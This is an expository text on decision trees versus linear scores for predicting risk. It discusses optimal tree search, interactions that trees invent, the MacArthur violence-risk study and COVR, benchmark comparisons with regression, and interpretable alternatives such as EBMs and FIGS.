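For risk models, the choice of loss matters as much as the search. In the court example the risks are 5%, 10%, 10% and 40%, all below one half, so a tree chosen to classify as many people as possible correctly will predict "no new arrest" in every leaf. Each extra leaf then adds a penalty of λ without reducing the error, so the optimal tree is a single leaf, and the search misses a large interaction that CART found. To avoid this, the designer can count a missed new arrest as, say, four times as bad as a false alarm, or optimise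 the AUC, both of which GOSDT allows.

### What the search costs

Finding the best tree is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, put the worst case at about (2k)^D subproblems for k yes/no factors and depth D. That is 160,000 for ten factors and depth four, but 320 billion for 100 factors and depth five. Numerical factors increase k quickly, because an age with 60 different values gives 59 possible thresholds. Leaving out some thresholds saves time but can exclude the best tree. In an example Lin and colleagues constructed, one common shortcut lowered the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

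According to Rudin and colleagues, the best methods in 2021 could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes/no factors in about ten minutes. On Monk 2, a classic test problem, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves and GOSDT produced one with nine. SPLIT, the method of Babbar and colleagues, is much faster because it searches fully only near the top of the tree. It chooses the top splits on the assumption that those below will be greedy, then replaces the greedy parts with optimal subtrees. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington, it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, with almost no loss of performance. Babbar and colleagues also prove that on some datasets SPLIT is almost perfectly accurate while a greedy tree is hardly better than a coin toss.

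Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, speed up the search by merging identical records into one weighted record. This made it up to 121 times as fast, and the tree is still optimal. A second version searches a small, changing set of candidate factors. It can handle deeper trees, but its result is optimal only for the set in use, so it cannot find the exclusive or if that set leaves out the blood-thinning drug. Stopping a search early is another risk, because methods based on dynamic programming tend to leave an incomplete tree that can be worse than a greedy one (*Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, 2026).

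On real data, optimal trees are usually only modestly more accurate than greedy ones. Babbar and colleagues cite comparisons in which the average gain was one or two percentage points, though it reached ten points on some datasets. This suggests that interactions that a greedy method misses completely are uncommon, or at least seldom change which category people end up in.

In March 2026, Xu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error of an optimal tree with L leaves is at most slightly more than that of the best possible tree of that size, plus the term proportional to L·log(dn)/n described earlier. For trees that minimise squared error, the proof needs no assumption about how common the factors are or how they relate to one another, so it covers far more realistic data than the merged-staircase theorem. But the guarantee covers only predictions. Two trees with different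 splits can predict almost equally well, so a low error doesn't show that the interactions in the tree are real.

### How a tree invents an interaction

Both greedy and optimal trees can also show an interaction that doesn't exist. Suppose a court has records on 1,000 people, of whom 100 have an earlier conviction. Half of the people with a conviction are unemployed, as are half of those without one. An earlier conviction adds 20 percentage points to the risk of a new arrest and unemployment adds 10, regardless of the other factor, so there is no interaction on the probability scale.

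Splitting on conviction lowers the impurity most, so the first split is on conviction and leaves branches of 900 and 100. The program then tests whether unemployment matters in each branch. The test statistic is the difference in risk divided by its standard error, and it must usually be at least 1.96. Suppose the rates in the sample equal the true risks.

| | No conviction | Earlier conviction |
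|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 |
| Risk if employed | 10% | 30% |
| Risk if unemployed | 20% | 40% |
| Difference | 10 points | 10 points |
| Standard error | 2.4 points | 9.5 points |
| Test statistic | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Chance of passing the test in a new sample | 99% | 18% |

The program splits the large branch and leaves the small one whole:

```
Earlier conviction?
├── no:  Unemployed?
│        ├── no:  10%
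│        └── yes: 20%
└── yes: 35%
```

Unemployment has the same effect on people with and without a conviction, and the two groups differ only in size, with one nine times as large as the other. But someone who reads this tree could easily conclude that unemployment matters only for people without a conviction. In the last row of the table, about four samples in five would produce the same misleading tree.

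Replacing the significance test with pruning doesn't help. The split on unemployment lowers the impurity of the whole tree by 0.00225 in the large branch and by 0.00025 in the small one, so any penalty between those two values keeps the split in the large branch and removes it from the small one. An optimal tree that minimises squared error with the same penalty has the same three leaves, because the small branch has too few people for a fourth leaf to reduce the total error by more than the penalty.

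Marshall found this pattern in a published tree for children with asthma, which first splits on whether the child was in hospital in the previous six months. Among those who were not, the tree classifies children as high risk if they had at least six physicians prescribing their asthma drugs and at least nine urgent clinic visits. That combination cannot appear in the same form on the branch for children who had been in hospital. Marshall doubts that restricting it to children who had stayed out of hospital is clinically meaningful, since it may matter just as much for the others.

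### Testing a one-sided split

A factor that appears on only one side of a tree may still have an effect on the other. The tree shows only that the factor separated the cases on the first side well enough to justify another leaf. The quickest check is to calculate the risks with and without the factor in the branch that wasn't split. In the court tree, those risks are 30% and 40%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to 29 percentage points. The data on those 100 people are therefore compatible with no effect of unemployment, and also with an effect almost three times as large as in the other branch.

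The right test for an interaction subtracts the effect in one branch from the effect in the other. Passing a test in one branch and failing it in the other is not evidence that the effects differ. Here the difference is 10 − 10 = 0 points, with a standard error of 9.8, so the interaction could be anything from about −19 to 19 points.

An analyst with enough records can test whether an interaction in a tree is real. The analyst sets aside half of the records in advance, grows the tree on the rest, and then fits a regression with the suspected product term to the half that was set aside. The test should use separate records because the program has already picked the splits that looked strongest in the data used to grow the tree. Marshall writes that there is no way to test whether the interactions in a tree are real, which is true if one has only the tree.

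The analyst also has to choose the scale beforehand. In this example, unemployment multiplies the odds of a new arrest by 2.25 for people without a conviction and by 1.56 for people with one. A logistic regression on a large enough sample would therefore correctly show an interaction in log-odds, although there is none in probability.

If there are too few records to set any aside, simulation can show how often the one-sided split would appear without an interaction. The analyst fits a model without interactions, uses it to generate many artificial sets of outcomes for the same people, and grows a tree on each. In the court example, most of those trees would have the one-sided split, so finding it in the real data would be very little evidence of an interaction.

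Even a proper test may need far more data than growing the tree did. Suppose unemployment had no effect on people with a conviction but added 10 points for everyone else. If one person in ten had a conviction, the court would need about 7,500 new records for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

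## What happened when trees replaced scores in predicting violence?

Before discharging a psychiatric patient, doctors sometimes have to judge whether the patient is likely to hurt someone. By the 1990s, research had found that statistical methods predicted violence more accurately than clinicians did, but clinicians seldom used them. In *A Comparison of Actuarial Methods for Identifying Repetitively Violent Patients*, Gardner, Lidz and colleagues (1996) thought that one obstacle was the arithmetic these methods required, so they tried a short tree of yes/no questions instead.

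They grew the tree with CART from the records of 784 patients at a psychiatric emergency room. It predicts the number of violent incidents per month (the number of patients in each leaf is in brackets):

```
Hostility score above 2?
├── no:  More than 3 earlier violent acts?
│        ├── no:  Heavy drug user?
│        │        ├── no:  0.18 (506)
│        │        └── yes: 0.70 (77)
│        └── yes: 0.70 (143)
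└── yes: Under 18?
         ├── no:  0.35 (27)
         └── yes: 2.75 (31)
```

The tree was compared with a regression that weighted age, hostility, drug use, and earlier and recent violent incidents. With a cut-off that flagged only the 3 or 4% of patients at highest risk, the tree flagged 7.7% of the patients who were later violent and the regression flagged 9.3%, a difference within sampling error. Both flagged about 1% of the patients who were not later violent. With looser cut-offs, the groups flagged by the two methods were again about equally violent.

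Gardner and colleagues concluded that the two methods were similarly accurate, and they recommended neither for routine use. They preferred the tree because clinicians could use it without calculations and because answering its questions produces statements about the patient that "provide reasons for the prediction".

### The argument that violence has several routes

The researchers behind the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, a large American study of psychiatric patients after discharge, made a stronger case for trees. Steadman, Silver and colleagues (2000), in *A classification tree approach to the development of actuarial violence risk assessment*, argued that most existing tools contained only main effects. Such tools don't reflect how clinicians work, because a clinician's next question depends on earlier answers. Monahan, Steadman and colleagues (2000), in *Developing a clinically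 useful actuarial tool for assessing violence risk*, added that different combinations of factors can lead to violence. The usual checklist asks everyone the same questions and adds up the weighted answers, whereas a tree can classify people as high risk based on many different combinations of factors.

But a points score also allows different routes to the same risk level. If five factors are worth one point each, there are ten ways to score exactly three. The study's 2001 book, *Rethinking Risk Assessment*, claims more specifically that the same factor could raise the risk of violence in one group, make no difference in another and lower it in a third. No linear score with fixed weights can represent this pattern, called a crossover. The statistical case for trees therefore depends on whether psychiatric patients show crossovers or other strong interactions.

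In *Identifying Subtypes of Civil Psychiatric Patients at High Risk for Violence*, Skeem and Mulvey looked for different types among 165 patients whom the study's trees classified as high risk. They found three groups, which largely matched the types they had expected. This supports the idea that different patients are at high risk for different reasons, but it doesn't show that those reasons interact.

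### Eleven groups of patients

The study recruited patients aged 18 to 40 from hospitals in Pittsburgh, Kansas City and Worcester, Massachusetts. Researchers interviewed them in hospital and tried to interview them twice more in the 20 weeks after discharge. They also spoke to someone who knew the patient, usually a relative, and checked arrest and hospital records. They defined violence as an assault that caused injury or involved a weapon, a sexual assault, or a threat with a weapon in hand. Of the 939 patients they followed, 176 (18.7%) were violent.

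The first tree, by Steadman and colleagues, drew on 134 possible risk factors. Of these, a psychopathy checklist best separated high-risk from low-risk patients, but even its short version takes over an hour. Monahan and colleagues wanted a tool for ordinary wards, so they removed 28 factors that were hard to obtain and grew a new tree from the other 106. They used CHAID, which picks the most statistically significant factor at each step, and required every group to have at least 50 patients.

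They called a group low risk if fewer than 9% of its members were violent, about half the average rate, and high risk if more than 37% were, about twice the average. They offered these cut-offs as illustrations and wrote that the choice must reflect legal or policy values. Any cut-off implies a judgement about how bad it is to miss a violent patient compared with raising a false alarm. Of 100 patients with a risk of 37%, 37 will be violent and 63 won't, so flagging them all makes sense only if missing a violent patient is at least 63/37, or about 1.7, times as bad as a false alarm. Bokhari and Hubert (2018), in *The Lack of Cross-Validation Can Lead to Inflated Results and Spurious Conclusions*, make essentially this calculation and remark that designers of violence tools are mostly reluctant to discuss how bad each error is.

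A single round of CHAID left more than half of the patients between the two cut-offs. Monahan and colleagues pooled these patients and grew a second tree for them, then a third for those who still fell in between. They called the result an iterative classification tree.

| Round | Patients at the start | Newly classified as high or low risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 939 | 429 (45.7%) |
| 2 | 510 | 167 (32.7%) |
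| 3 | 343 | 86 (25.1%) |

After three rounds the patients were in 11 groups, and 72.6% of them were in a high-risk or low-risk group. The AUC was 0.80.

| | Low risk | Unclassified | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 478 | 257 | 204 |
| Violent within 20 weeks | 22 | 62 | 92 |
| Rate | 5% | 24% | 45% |

The groups differ a great deal, although more than half of the high-risk patients were not violent during the 20 weeks.

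Each later split in a tree has fewer records to work with. Pooling helps with this weakness by bringing patients from different leaves back together, so all 510 are available to the second tree. But it also makes a path harder to state. Part of the reason for a third-round prediction is that the patient reached none of the high-risk or low-risk groups in the first two rounds, which may happen in several ways.

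### Two patients with a violent arrest

Some paths through the tree have only two questions. The first is about the seriousness of the patient's earlier arrests. If a man reports an arrest for a violent crime, the clinician then asks whether he has recently fantasised about being violent. If he says yes, the assessment ends, and he belongs to a group in which about 53% of patients were violent.

Suppose another man with the same kind of arrest says he has had no such fantasies. The clinician then checks whether he has a diagnosis of schizophrenia. If he does, he belongs to a group in which about 7% were violent.

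Schizophrenia leads to a low-risk group in comparison with other psychiatric patients, many of whom have drug, alcohol or personality problems. Gardner and colleagues found something similar in their emergency room. Of the patients with schizophrenia or delusions, 17.6% were later violent, compared with 41.7% of the others, partly because the first group were older and had fewer earlier incidents. However, surveys that also include non-patients have linked psychotic symptoms to a higher risk of violence.

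A linear score would also rank these two men in this order, so the gap between 53% and 7% is weaker evidence for the argument about routes than it looks. Across the whole sample, serious arrests and violent fantasies were associated with more violence, and schizophrenia with less. The tree doesn't divide patients with fantasies by diagnosis, but schizophrenia may well lower their risk too, as with the one-sided split on unemployment in the court example.

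Both paths also rely on the patient's honesty. For a patient with schizophrenia and a violent arrest, a single answer about fantasies determines whether the tree assigns a risk of 53% or 7%. In the study, a federal certificate protected what patients disclosed, and their answers had no effect on their care. *The Classification of Violence Risk* (2006), an article by the developers of software based on the study, warns that clinicians won't be able to offer this protection when they use the tool for real decisions.

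### An AUC measured on the same patients

Monahan and colleagues calculated the AUC of 0.80 on the same patients they had used to grow the tree. They decided against cross-validation, quoting Gardner and colleagues' view that it "wastes information that ought to be used estimating the model". But as Bokhari and Hubert point out, Gardner's team had checked its own regression by bootstrapping, or refitting the model to many random samples of the same patients. This suggested that the accuracy figures were only about 1.5% too high. However, that regression had just a few factors, while the iterative tree was built from 106 candidate factors, so there was far more opportunity to fit noise.

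Monahan and colleagues used bootstrapping to put a range around the violence rate in each of the 11 groups. For the group with a rate of 53%, the range was 41% to 64%, and for the group with a rate of 7%, it was 1% to 12%. These ranges show how much the rate in a fixed group might vary by chance, but they leave out the error from searching for groups with unusual rates.

The same search also makes it hard to interpret the share of patients classified. Suppose everyone has a risk of 18.7%, and an irrelevant factor picks out 50 patients. There is a 3% chance that four or fewer of them will be violent, which would make them a low-risk group. If each of 106 irrelevant factors picked out 50 patients, about three of these groups would look low risk by chance. Repeating the search on patients not yet classified as high or low risk can produce more such groups.

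Silver, Smith and Banks (2000), in *Constructing actuarial devices for predicting recidivism*, tested the iterative method on a large reoffending dataset, this time with cross-validation. The method classified more people as high or low risk than standard methods did, a number that its extra rounds directly increase. It was no better than more traditional methods on a variety of other measures.

### From one tree to ten

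The researchers had two trees for the same patients, one built from 134 factors with an AUC of 0.82 and one from 106 factors with an AUC of 0.80. Bokhari and Hubert report that the correlation between the two trees' predictions was only 0.52. Two trees can therefore be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about many individual patients.

The MacArthur team took this to mean that each tree captured a different interactive process behind violence. Another possible explanation is that each tree contains splits that fit the noise in these particular patients. Combining trees would help in either case, because it adds information and averages out some of the noise.

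The team then combined ten trees. They kept the second tree, which starts with the seriousness of earlier arrests, and made CHAID start nine others with different factors, such as age, drug abuse or violent fantasies. A patient gains one point for each tree that rates them high risk, loses one for each that rates them low risk, and gets zero for each of the rest. The total runs from −10 to 10. On the original 939 patients, the AUC was 0.88 with ten trees and 0.83 with two.

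The team then used a regression to check whether all ten were necessary, and found that five gave the same AUC. They divided the totals from those five trees into five risk groups:

| Total | Patients | Violent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −3 | 343 | 4 | 1% |
| −2 to −1 | 248 | 19 | 8% |
| 0 to 1 | 183 | 48 | 26% |
| 2 to 3 | 102 | 57 | 56% |
| 4 to 5 | 63 | 48 | 76% |

Although the project began as an alternative to point scores, its final model also adds up points. Each point comes from a whole tree instead of a single factor, so the model can still include interactions between factors within each tree.

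### Tests on new patients

The developers turned the ten trees into a commercial program, the Classification of Violence Risk (COVR), and several of the developers had a financial interest in it. In 2002 and 2003 they tested it on new patients at three hospitals in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. The program put 62 of the 700 patients in the high-risk category (the top two groups in the table) and 252 in the low-risk category (the bottom group). The researchers followed only the high-risk patients and a random sample of the low-risk ones because they lacked the money to follow more. They obtained follow-up data on 157 people, 55 at high risk and 102 at low risk.

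| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to be violent | 1% | 64% |
| Violent, original definition | 9% | 35% |
| Violent, wider definition | 9% | 49% |

On the study's original definition, 19 of the 55 high-risk patients were violent, and the researchers reported an AUC of 0.63. While going through the records, they noticed other high-risk patients who seemed to have been violent but didn't meet the definition. One had a fistfight on the hospital grounds minutes after discharge, and nobody had recorded whether the other person was hurt. They therefore widened the definition to include violence in hospitals and jails, likely injuries, and an incident shortly after the 20 weeks. This added eight high-risk patients and no low-risk ones, and the reported AUC rose to 0.70. (The counts themselves imply slightly higher values, 0.70 and 0.76.)

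The researchers applied the wider definition to all the patients without knowing their risk category, but they acknowledged that changing an outcome after seeing the data can introduce bias. Even with the wider definition, the high-risk rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 62%, just short of the expected 64%. For the low-risk group, the interval is about 5% to 16%, well above 1%. The program separated the two groups, but by much less than the original figures suggested. The test was also easier than classifying patients on a ward, because it left out the 386 patients between the high-risk and low-risk groups.

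Bokhari and Hubert compare this test with four later ones by other researchers. In each, they count a patient as flagged if COVR put them in one of the top two groups.

| Patients | Violent overall | AUC | Flagged patients who were violent | Violent patients whom COVR flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 939 | 19% | 0.88 | 64% | 60% |
| Developers' test, wider definition (2005) | 23% | 0.70 | 49% | 75% |
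| Forensic inpatients (2009) | 52% | 0.73 | 91% | 37% |
| British sample (2010) | 24% | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
| Forensic hospital (2011) | 15% | 0.73 | 45% | 41% |
| General psychiatric patients in Sweden (2011) | 6% | 0.77 | 36% | 21% |

None of the tests came close to 0.88. The 91% among forensic inpatients is less impressive than it looks, since more than half of that sample was violent anyway. The developers can fairly reply that they had recommended COVR only for patients leaving acute psychiatric wards in the United States, while these later samples came from other countries or other kinds of hospital. But that doesn't explain the drop in their own test, which used the intended kind of patient.

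Bokhari and Hubert also used data from the original 939 patients, with 31 factors from the earlier models. Their first tree had no minimum group size. It misclassified only eight patients in the data used to build it, but its cross-validation error was 29.6%, higher than the 18.7% error from predicting that nobody will be violent. A small tree with at least 48 patients in each leaf did slightly better than that prediction, with an error of 17.9%.

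They then fitted a random forest, which had an AUC of 0.75 on patients left out of the individual trees. That is close to the results on new patients, which suggests that much of the original 0.88 came from fitting and testing on the same people. A logistic regression did slightly better than the forest in both AUC and cross-validated error. If important factors often reversed their effects from one group of patients to another, the forest should have had an advantage. A sample with only 176 violent patients is small for detecting interactions, so this result doesn't rule them out. But these data give little reason to think a checklist of weighted factors seriously misdescribes the risk of violence.

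### Tracing a result through ten trees

With the single tree, a clinician could write the whole reason for an estimate in a few words, such as "violent arrest, recent violent fantasies, 53%". The ten-tree model is harder to trace. COVR can draw on 40 risk factors, and *The Classification of Violence Risk* explains that the calculations were too laborious to do with pencil and paper. The program is still quick for the clinician to use, requiring only a chart review and an interview of five to ten minutes. It produces a report with the estimated risk, a confidence interval and a list of the factors used in the estimate.

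A list of factors is much less informative than a path through a tree because it doesn't show which answers raised or lowered the risk, or what would have happened if one of them had been different. If correcting a mistaken arrest record changed one of the five trees from high risk to average, a patient with a total of 2 would drop to 1, and the estimate would fall from 56% to 26%. A patient with a total of 3 would drop to 2, but the estimate would stay at 56%. The same factor may also appear in several trees, at a different place in each. To find out how much a disputed fact matters, someone has to run the program again.

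COVR's developers recommend that the clinician responsible for the patient review its estimate together with other information, without altering the number. If a patient contradicts the chart, for example by denying ever having been arrested when the file mentions charges, they advise the clinician to raise this with the patient, who may have a good explanation. A clinician who still doesn't believe the patient should enter the answer as missing instead of choosing between the two accounts.

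COVR uses ten trees and can still give an estimate if at least five have no missing answers, so a dispute about one fact need not stop the assessment. With the single tree from 2000, a clinician who couldn't establish the patient's arrest history could not have got past the first question.

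## Do trees predict risk better than linear scores, and can one model have the strengths of both?

The MacArthur study found no clear advantage for trees over regression, but it followed only 939 patients. Larger comparisons show that whether trees predict better depends on the number of records, how predictable the outcome is, and whether the model uses one tree or many. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, either by averaging them, as a random forest does, or by boosting, which grows trees one after another, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Unlike a single small tree, an ensemble of several hundred is too large for a person to read.

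### Sample size and predictability

Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, compared the two methods on 36 real datasets with yes/no outcomes. They trained each method on larger and larger samples, up to 1.2 million records in one case, and tested it on records they had held back.

Logistic regression usually did better on small samples. It then levelled off because it has a fixed number of weights, and more records can improve their precision only up to a point. Trees kept improving because more records allow more leaves. On one dataset, trees overtook regression in accuracy at about 10,000 records but were still behind on AUC at about 40,000. On a dataset of patents, trees overtook regression on AUC only after 100,000 records.

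Predictability also mattered. Perlich and colleagues measured it by the best AUC that any method reached. Where it was 0.85 or more (leaving out three datasets that were too easy to show a difference between the methods), trees had the higher AUC on 16 of 20 datasets and regression on two. Where it was 0.80 or less, regression won on eight of 13 datasets and trees on one. (These counts come from the paper's table of results. Its text lists one more win for trees.) Most models of human behaviour and health are in the less predictable group. When outcomes are noisy, a search through thousands of possible splits finds many that only fit the noise.

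These counts overstate how well single trees did, because Perlich and colleagues counted a dataset as a win for trees if either a single tree or an average of ten trees did best. The average had a higher AUC than the single tree on 15 datasets and a lower one on two.

The single trees in this comparison were also unpruned, which made them hard to read. Pruning for accuracy can merge a leaf with a risk of 80% and a leaf with a risk of 90%, since both predict "yes", but the tree can then no longer rank one group above the other. Leaving the trees unpruned and pulling the estimates in small leaves towards 50% raised the AUC on 22 datasets and lowered it on two.

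By choosing the sample sizes, a researcher could make either trees or regression look better. With sizes that favor trees, trees have a higher AUC than regression on 23 of the 36 datasets and a lower AUC on two. With sizes that favor regression, those counts are ten and 17.

### Clinical prediction

Medical datasets are often small. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning, a category that included single trees, random forests and neural networks. The median study had 1,250 patients.

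The studies contained 282 usable comparisons of AUC between regression and machine learning. In the 145 with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero, with a fairly wide confidence interval. If regression had an AUC of 0.75, machine learning's could be between about 0.71 and 0.78. In the other 137, machine learning did better, by the equivalent of an AUC of 0.81 against 0.75 for regression. A common flaw in these comparisons was tuning the model or choosing its factors on the same patients later used to test it, which favours flexible methods.

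Single trees were the most popular kind of machine learning, used in 30 of the 71 studies, but they did worse than the other kinds. The regressions were seldom as good as they could have been. Only seven studies clearly checked whether a factor such as age had a curved effect, and 63 didn't mention interactions. Because 56 studies didn't address calibration, the review offers little evidence on whether either method's risk estimates were accurate.

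### Reoffending in Florida and Kentucky

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) tested the same methods on two datasets about reoffending, one covering 1,954 people in Broward County, Florida, and the other about 250,000 in Kentucky. The outcome was a new charge within two years. In Kentucky, only charges that led to a conviction counted.

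| AUC on people left out of the training data | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Single tree (CART) | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Three-item points score | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.605 | 0.711 |

The single tree predicted much worse than regression in Broward and as well as regression in Kentucky, much as the learning curves would suggest. But a judge couldn't necessarily read the Kentucky tree, because Wang and colleagues let it grow to a depth of between five and ten, and a tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves.

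In Broward, the tree did no better than a score that gives one point each for being 31 or younger, having at least four earlier misdemeanour charges, and having been charged in the last three years. Totals of zero, one, two and three correspond to risks of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%.

The source of the training data mattered more than the method. When Wang and colleagues trained models in Kentucky and tested them in Broward, the AUC of regression and the ensembles fell by 0.035 to 0.054. This drop was larger than the gap between regression and boosted trees in either place.

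### Curves or interactions?

Boosted trees can fit curves as well as interactions, and either could explain why they predicted risk better than the linear score in Kentucky. The risk of reoffending there is highest for people in their early to mid 30s and then declines with age. A tree can capture this rise and fall with two splits on age, but a linear score with one weight for age can't. Boosted trees would therefore beat the score even if age had the same effect on everyone.

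A fair test lets the regression fit curves too. One way is to boost trees with only one split each. Each tree uses a single factor, so their sum can fit curves but not interactions. If deeper trees tuned with equal care predict better, the improvement comes from interactions on the scale where the trees are added.

A competition run by FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, allows a similar comparison. FICO released about 10,000 applications for home equity loans and asked for models that were both accurate and explainable. Entrants had 23 factors for predicting whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within two years, as about half did. Rudin's slides *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* give an accuracy of 73.8% for her team's additive model and 73% for the best boosted trees. FICO gave the additive model a special award,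 and IBM won first prize with a model that had six questions and an accuracy of 71.8%.

In *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe the additive model and give a fuller comparison. They ran the standard methods twice, first on the original factors and then on factors cut into steps.

| Accuracy on held-out applications | Original factors | Factors in steps |
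|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Single tree (CART) | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Additive model, one layer | | 73.6% |
| Additive model, two layers | | 73.8% |

A linear score can capture a nonlinear relationship by adding points in steps. For an outside credit rating, where higher is better, the model adds 0.768 risk points if the rating is below 81, another 0.595 if it is below 76, another 0.748 below 71 and another 0.782 below 64. It also subtracts 1.094 from everyone with a known rating. An applicant with a rating of 78 therefore gets −0.326 points, and one with a rating of 33 gets 1.799. The step weights cannot be negative, so a worse rating never lowers the estimated risk.

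Boosted trees beat logistic regression by one percentage point on the original factors. When the factors are coded as steps, the gap shrinks to 0.1 points, and regression has a marginally higher AUC (0.801 against 0.800). Both methods had the same inputs, but only the boosted trees could model interactions between them, so interactions added almost nothing here.

Curves also explain only part of the improvement, because boosted trees, which can make their own steps, still gained 2.3 points from ready-made ones. Coarser factors leave less noise to fit, and the steps let a model give separate weights to missing values, which the original data code as −7, −8 or −9. Accuracy varied by about two points from one test sample to another, so the ranking of the top few models means little.

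The two-layer model allows weak interactions between factors. It sorts the factors into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history, and calculates a separate risk from each group. It then takes a weighted sum of the ten risks and converts that into a final probability. Factors within a group interact because if someone's late payments already imply a risk near 100%, one more late payment can hardly raise it. The one-layer version lacks these interactions and is only 0.2 points less accurate.

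In Kentucky, interactions may matter more. Wang and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to factors split into steps. This model's AUC was 0.748, which beat ordinary regression by 0.003, while boosted trees beat it by 0.014. Across the twelve outcomes they studied, using steps closed between none and about two-thirds of the gap between ordinary regression and boosted trees. Interactions probably explain some of the rest, but the stepped model could use at most 15 of the 40 or so factors, which may also explain some of it.

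A linear score and a tree can have the same AUC even when interactions are present. In the court example their AUCs were equal, and only a calibration check within the highest-risk group would reveal the score's error.

### Recent benchmarks

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 79 of which had yes/no outcomes. On those 79, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model with curves and a few pairwise interactions, performed slightly better than the other methods. Logistic regression, greedy trees and optimal trees did not rank in a consistent order. Features of a dataset, such as its size or how much the two outcomes overlapped, mostly failed to predict which method would perform best, so a designer has to try several methods on the data at hand.

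For numeric outcomes, single trees generally predicted better than linear models but worse than EBMs. The trees in this benchmark had at most six levels, so they were closer to readable than the Kentucky tree. Optimal trees were smaller and slightly less accurate than greedy ones, and took about a hundred times as long to train.

The benchmark didn't include tree ensembles or tabular foundation models. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, and they predict new cases directly from a table of past ones. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) found that their model, TabPFN, beat carefully tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 records. *TabArena*, a benchmark that Erickson and colleagues started in 2025, also found foundation models strongest on smaller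 datasets, with boosted trees still competitive overall. Many risk datasets are that small, so the most accurate model for them may now be a foundation model rather than a tree or a score. But people can't check a foundation model's prediction by following a path, as they can with a tree, or by adding up points, as they can with a score.

### Curves with a few chosen pairs

Several methods try to keep the readability of a score or a small tree while adding some of what it lacks. The EBM starts from the score. Its equation is

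log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …,

where f₁ is a curve for the first factor and f₁₂ is a grid of values for a pair of factors. The program goes through the factors in turn, fits a very small tree on one factor to the remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of it to that factor's curve. After many rounds, it checks which pairs would reduce the errors further and adds grids for the best ones.

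An EBM can represent any interaction between two factors, including the exclusive or. It can also detect these interactions, because it tests pairs of factors directly, as GUIDE does. It can't represent a three-factor interaction, which a tree of depth three can.

To follow a prediction, a reader looks up the person's value on every curve and grid, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Each step is easy, but a model for Kentucky can have about 40 curves. The curves may also rise and fall in ways that are hard to justify to that person.

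A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee better risk estimates. For violent reoffending in Kentucky, the EBM had an AUC of 0.777, compared with 0.744 for a five-item points score. But when Wang and colleagues checked calibration, the actual rate of violence rose fairly steadily with the points score and irregularly with the EBM's estimates.

The best-known argument for this kind of model comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. In the data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals knew they were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care. If hospitals had sent them home because a model rated them low-risk, some could have died.

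In an additive model, a doctor can see that asthma lowers the estimated risk and can remove that term without changing the others. A neural network trained on the same data could contain the same pattern without anyone noticing. In a tree, asthma might appear on one branch, several or none, so a reader would have to compare many paths to find the problem.

The asthma effect isn't an interaction, so an ordinary linear score would have shown it just as clearly. Removing the term doesn't reveal the true risk for patients with asthma who are sent home, because the data contain few such patients.

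### Sums of small trees

FIGS, the method from *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums*, starts from the tree instead. At each step, it either splits a leaf in an existing tree or begins a new tree, whichever reduces the error most. It evaluates each split on the errors that remain after subtracting the other trees' predictions. The designer limits the total number of splits.

Suppose the court from the earlier example also records missed hearings, and a missed hearing adds six percentage points to everyone's risk. A single tree would need eight leaves to show this. FIGS can use two trees:

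```
Tree 1                                Tree 2
Earlier arrest?                       Missed hearing?
├── no:  Under 25?                    ├── no:  +0
│        ├── no:   5%                 └── yes: +6
│        └── yes: 10%
└── yes: Under 25?
         ├── no:  10%
         └── yes: 40%
```

The first tree gives the 22-year-old with an earlier arrest and a missed hearing 40%, and the second adds six percentage points, for a total of 46%. The program can estimate those six points from all the records instead of separately in each of four groups.

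Factors can interact only if they are in the same tree, so this model includes an interaction between age and earlier arrest but treats missed hearings as a separate effect. A reader has to go through every tree and add up the results. If a fact is wrong, the reader can see how many points it changed, which wasn't possible with the votes of COVR's ten trees. But FIGS still chooses one split at a time, so, like CART, it can miss an exclusive-or interaction.

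### Shrinking the leaves

A leaf that few people reach gives an unreliable estimate. If three people reach a leaf and all three reoffend, the tree predicts a risk of 100%. *Hierarchical Shrinkage* (Agarwal, Tan and colleagues, 2022) corrects this without changing the tree's questions. It moves each estimate towards those of the larger groups above it, and moves it further where there are fewer people.

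The calculation starts with the average risk for everyone and follows the path down. At each split, it adds the change in risk divided by

1 + λ/N,

where N is the number of people in the group before the split. The designer usually chooses λ by cross-validation.

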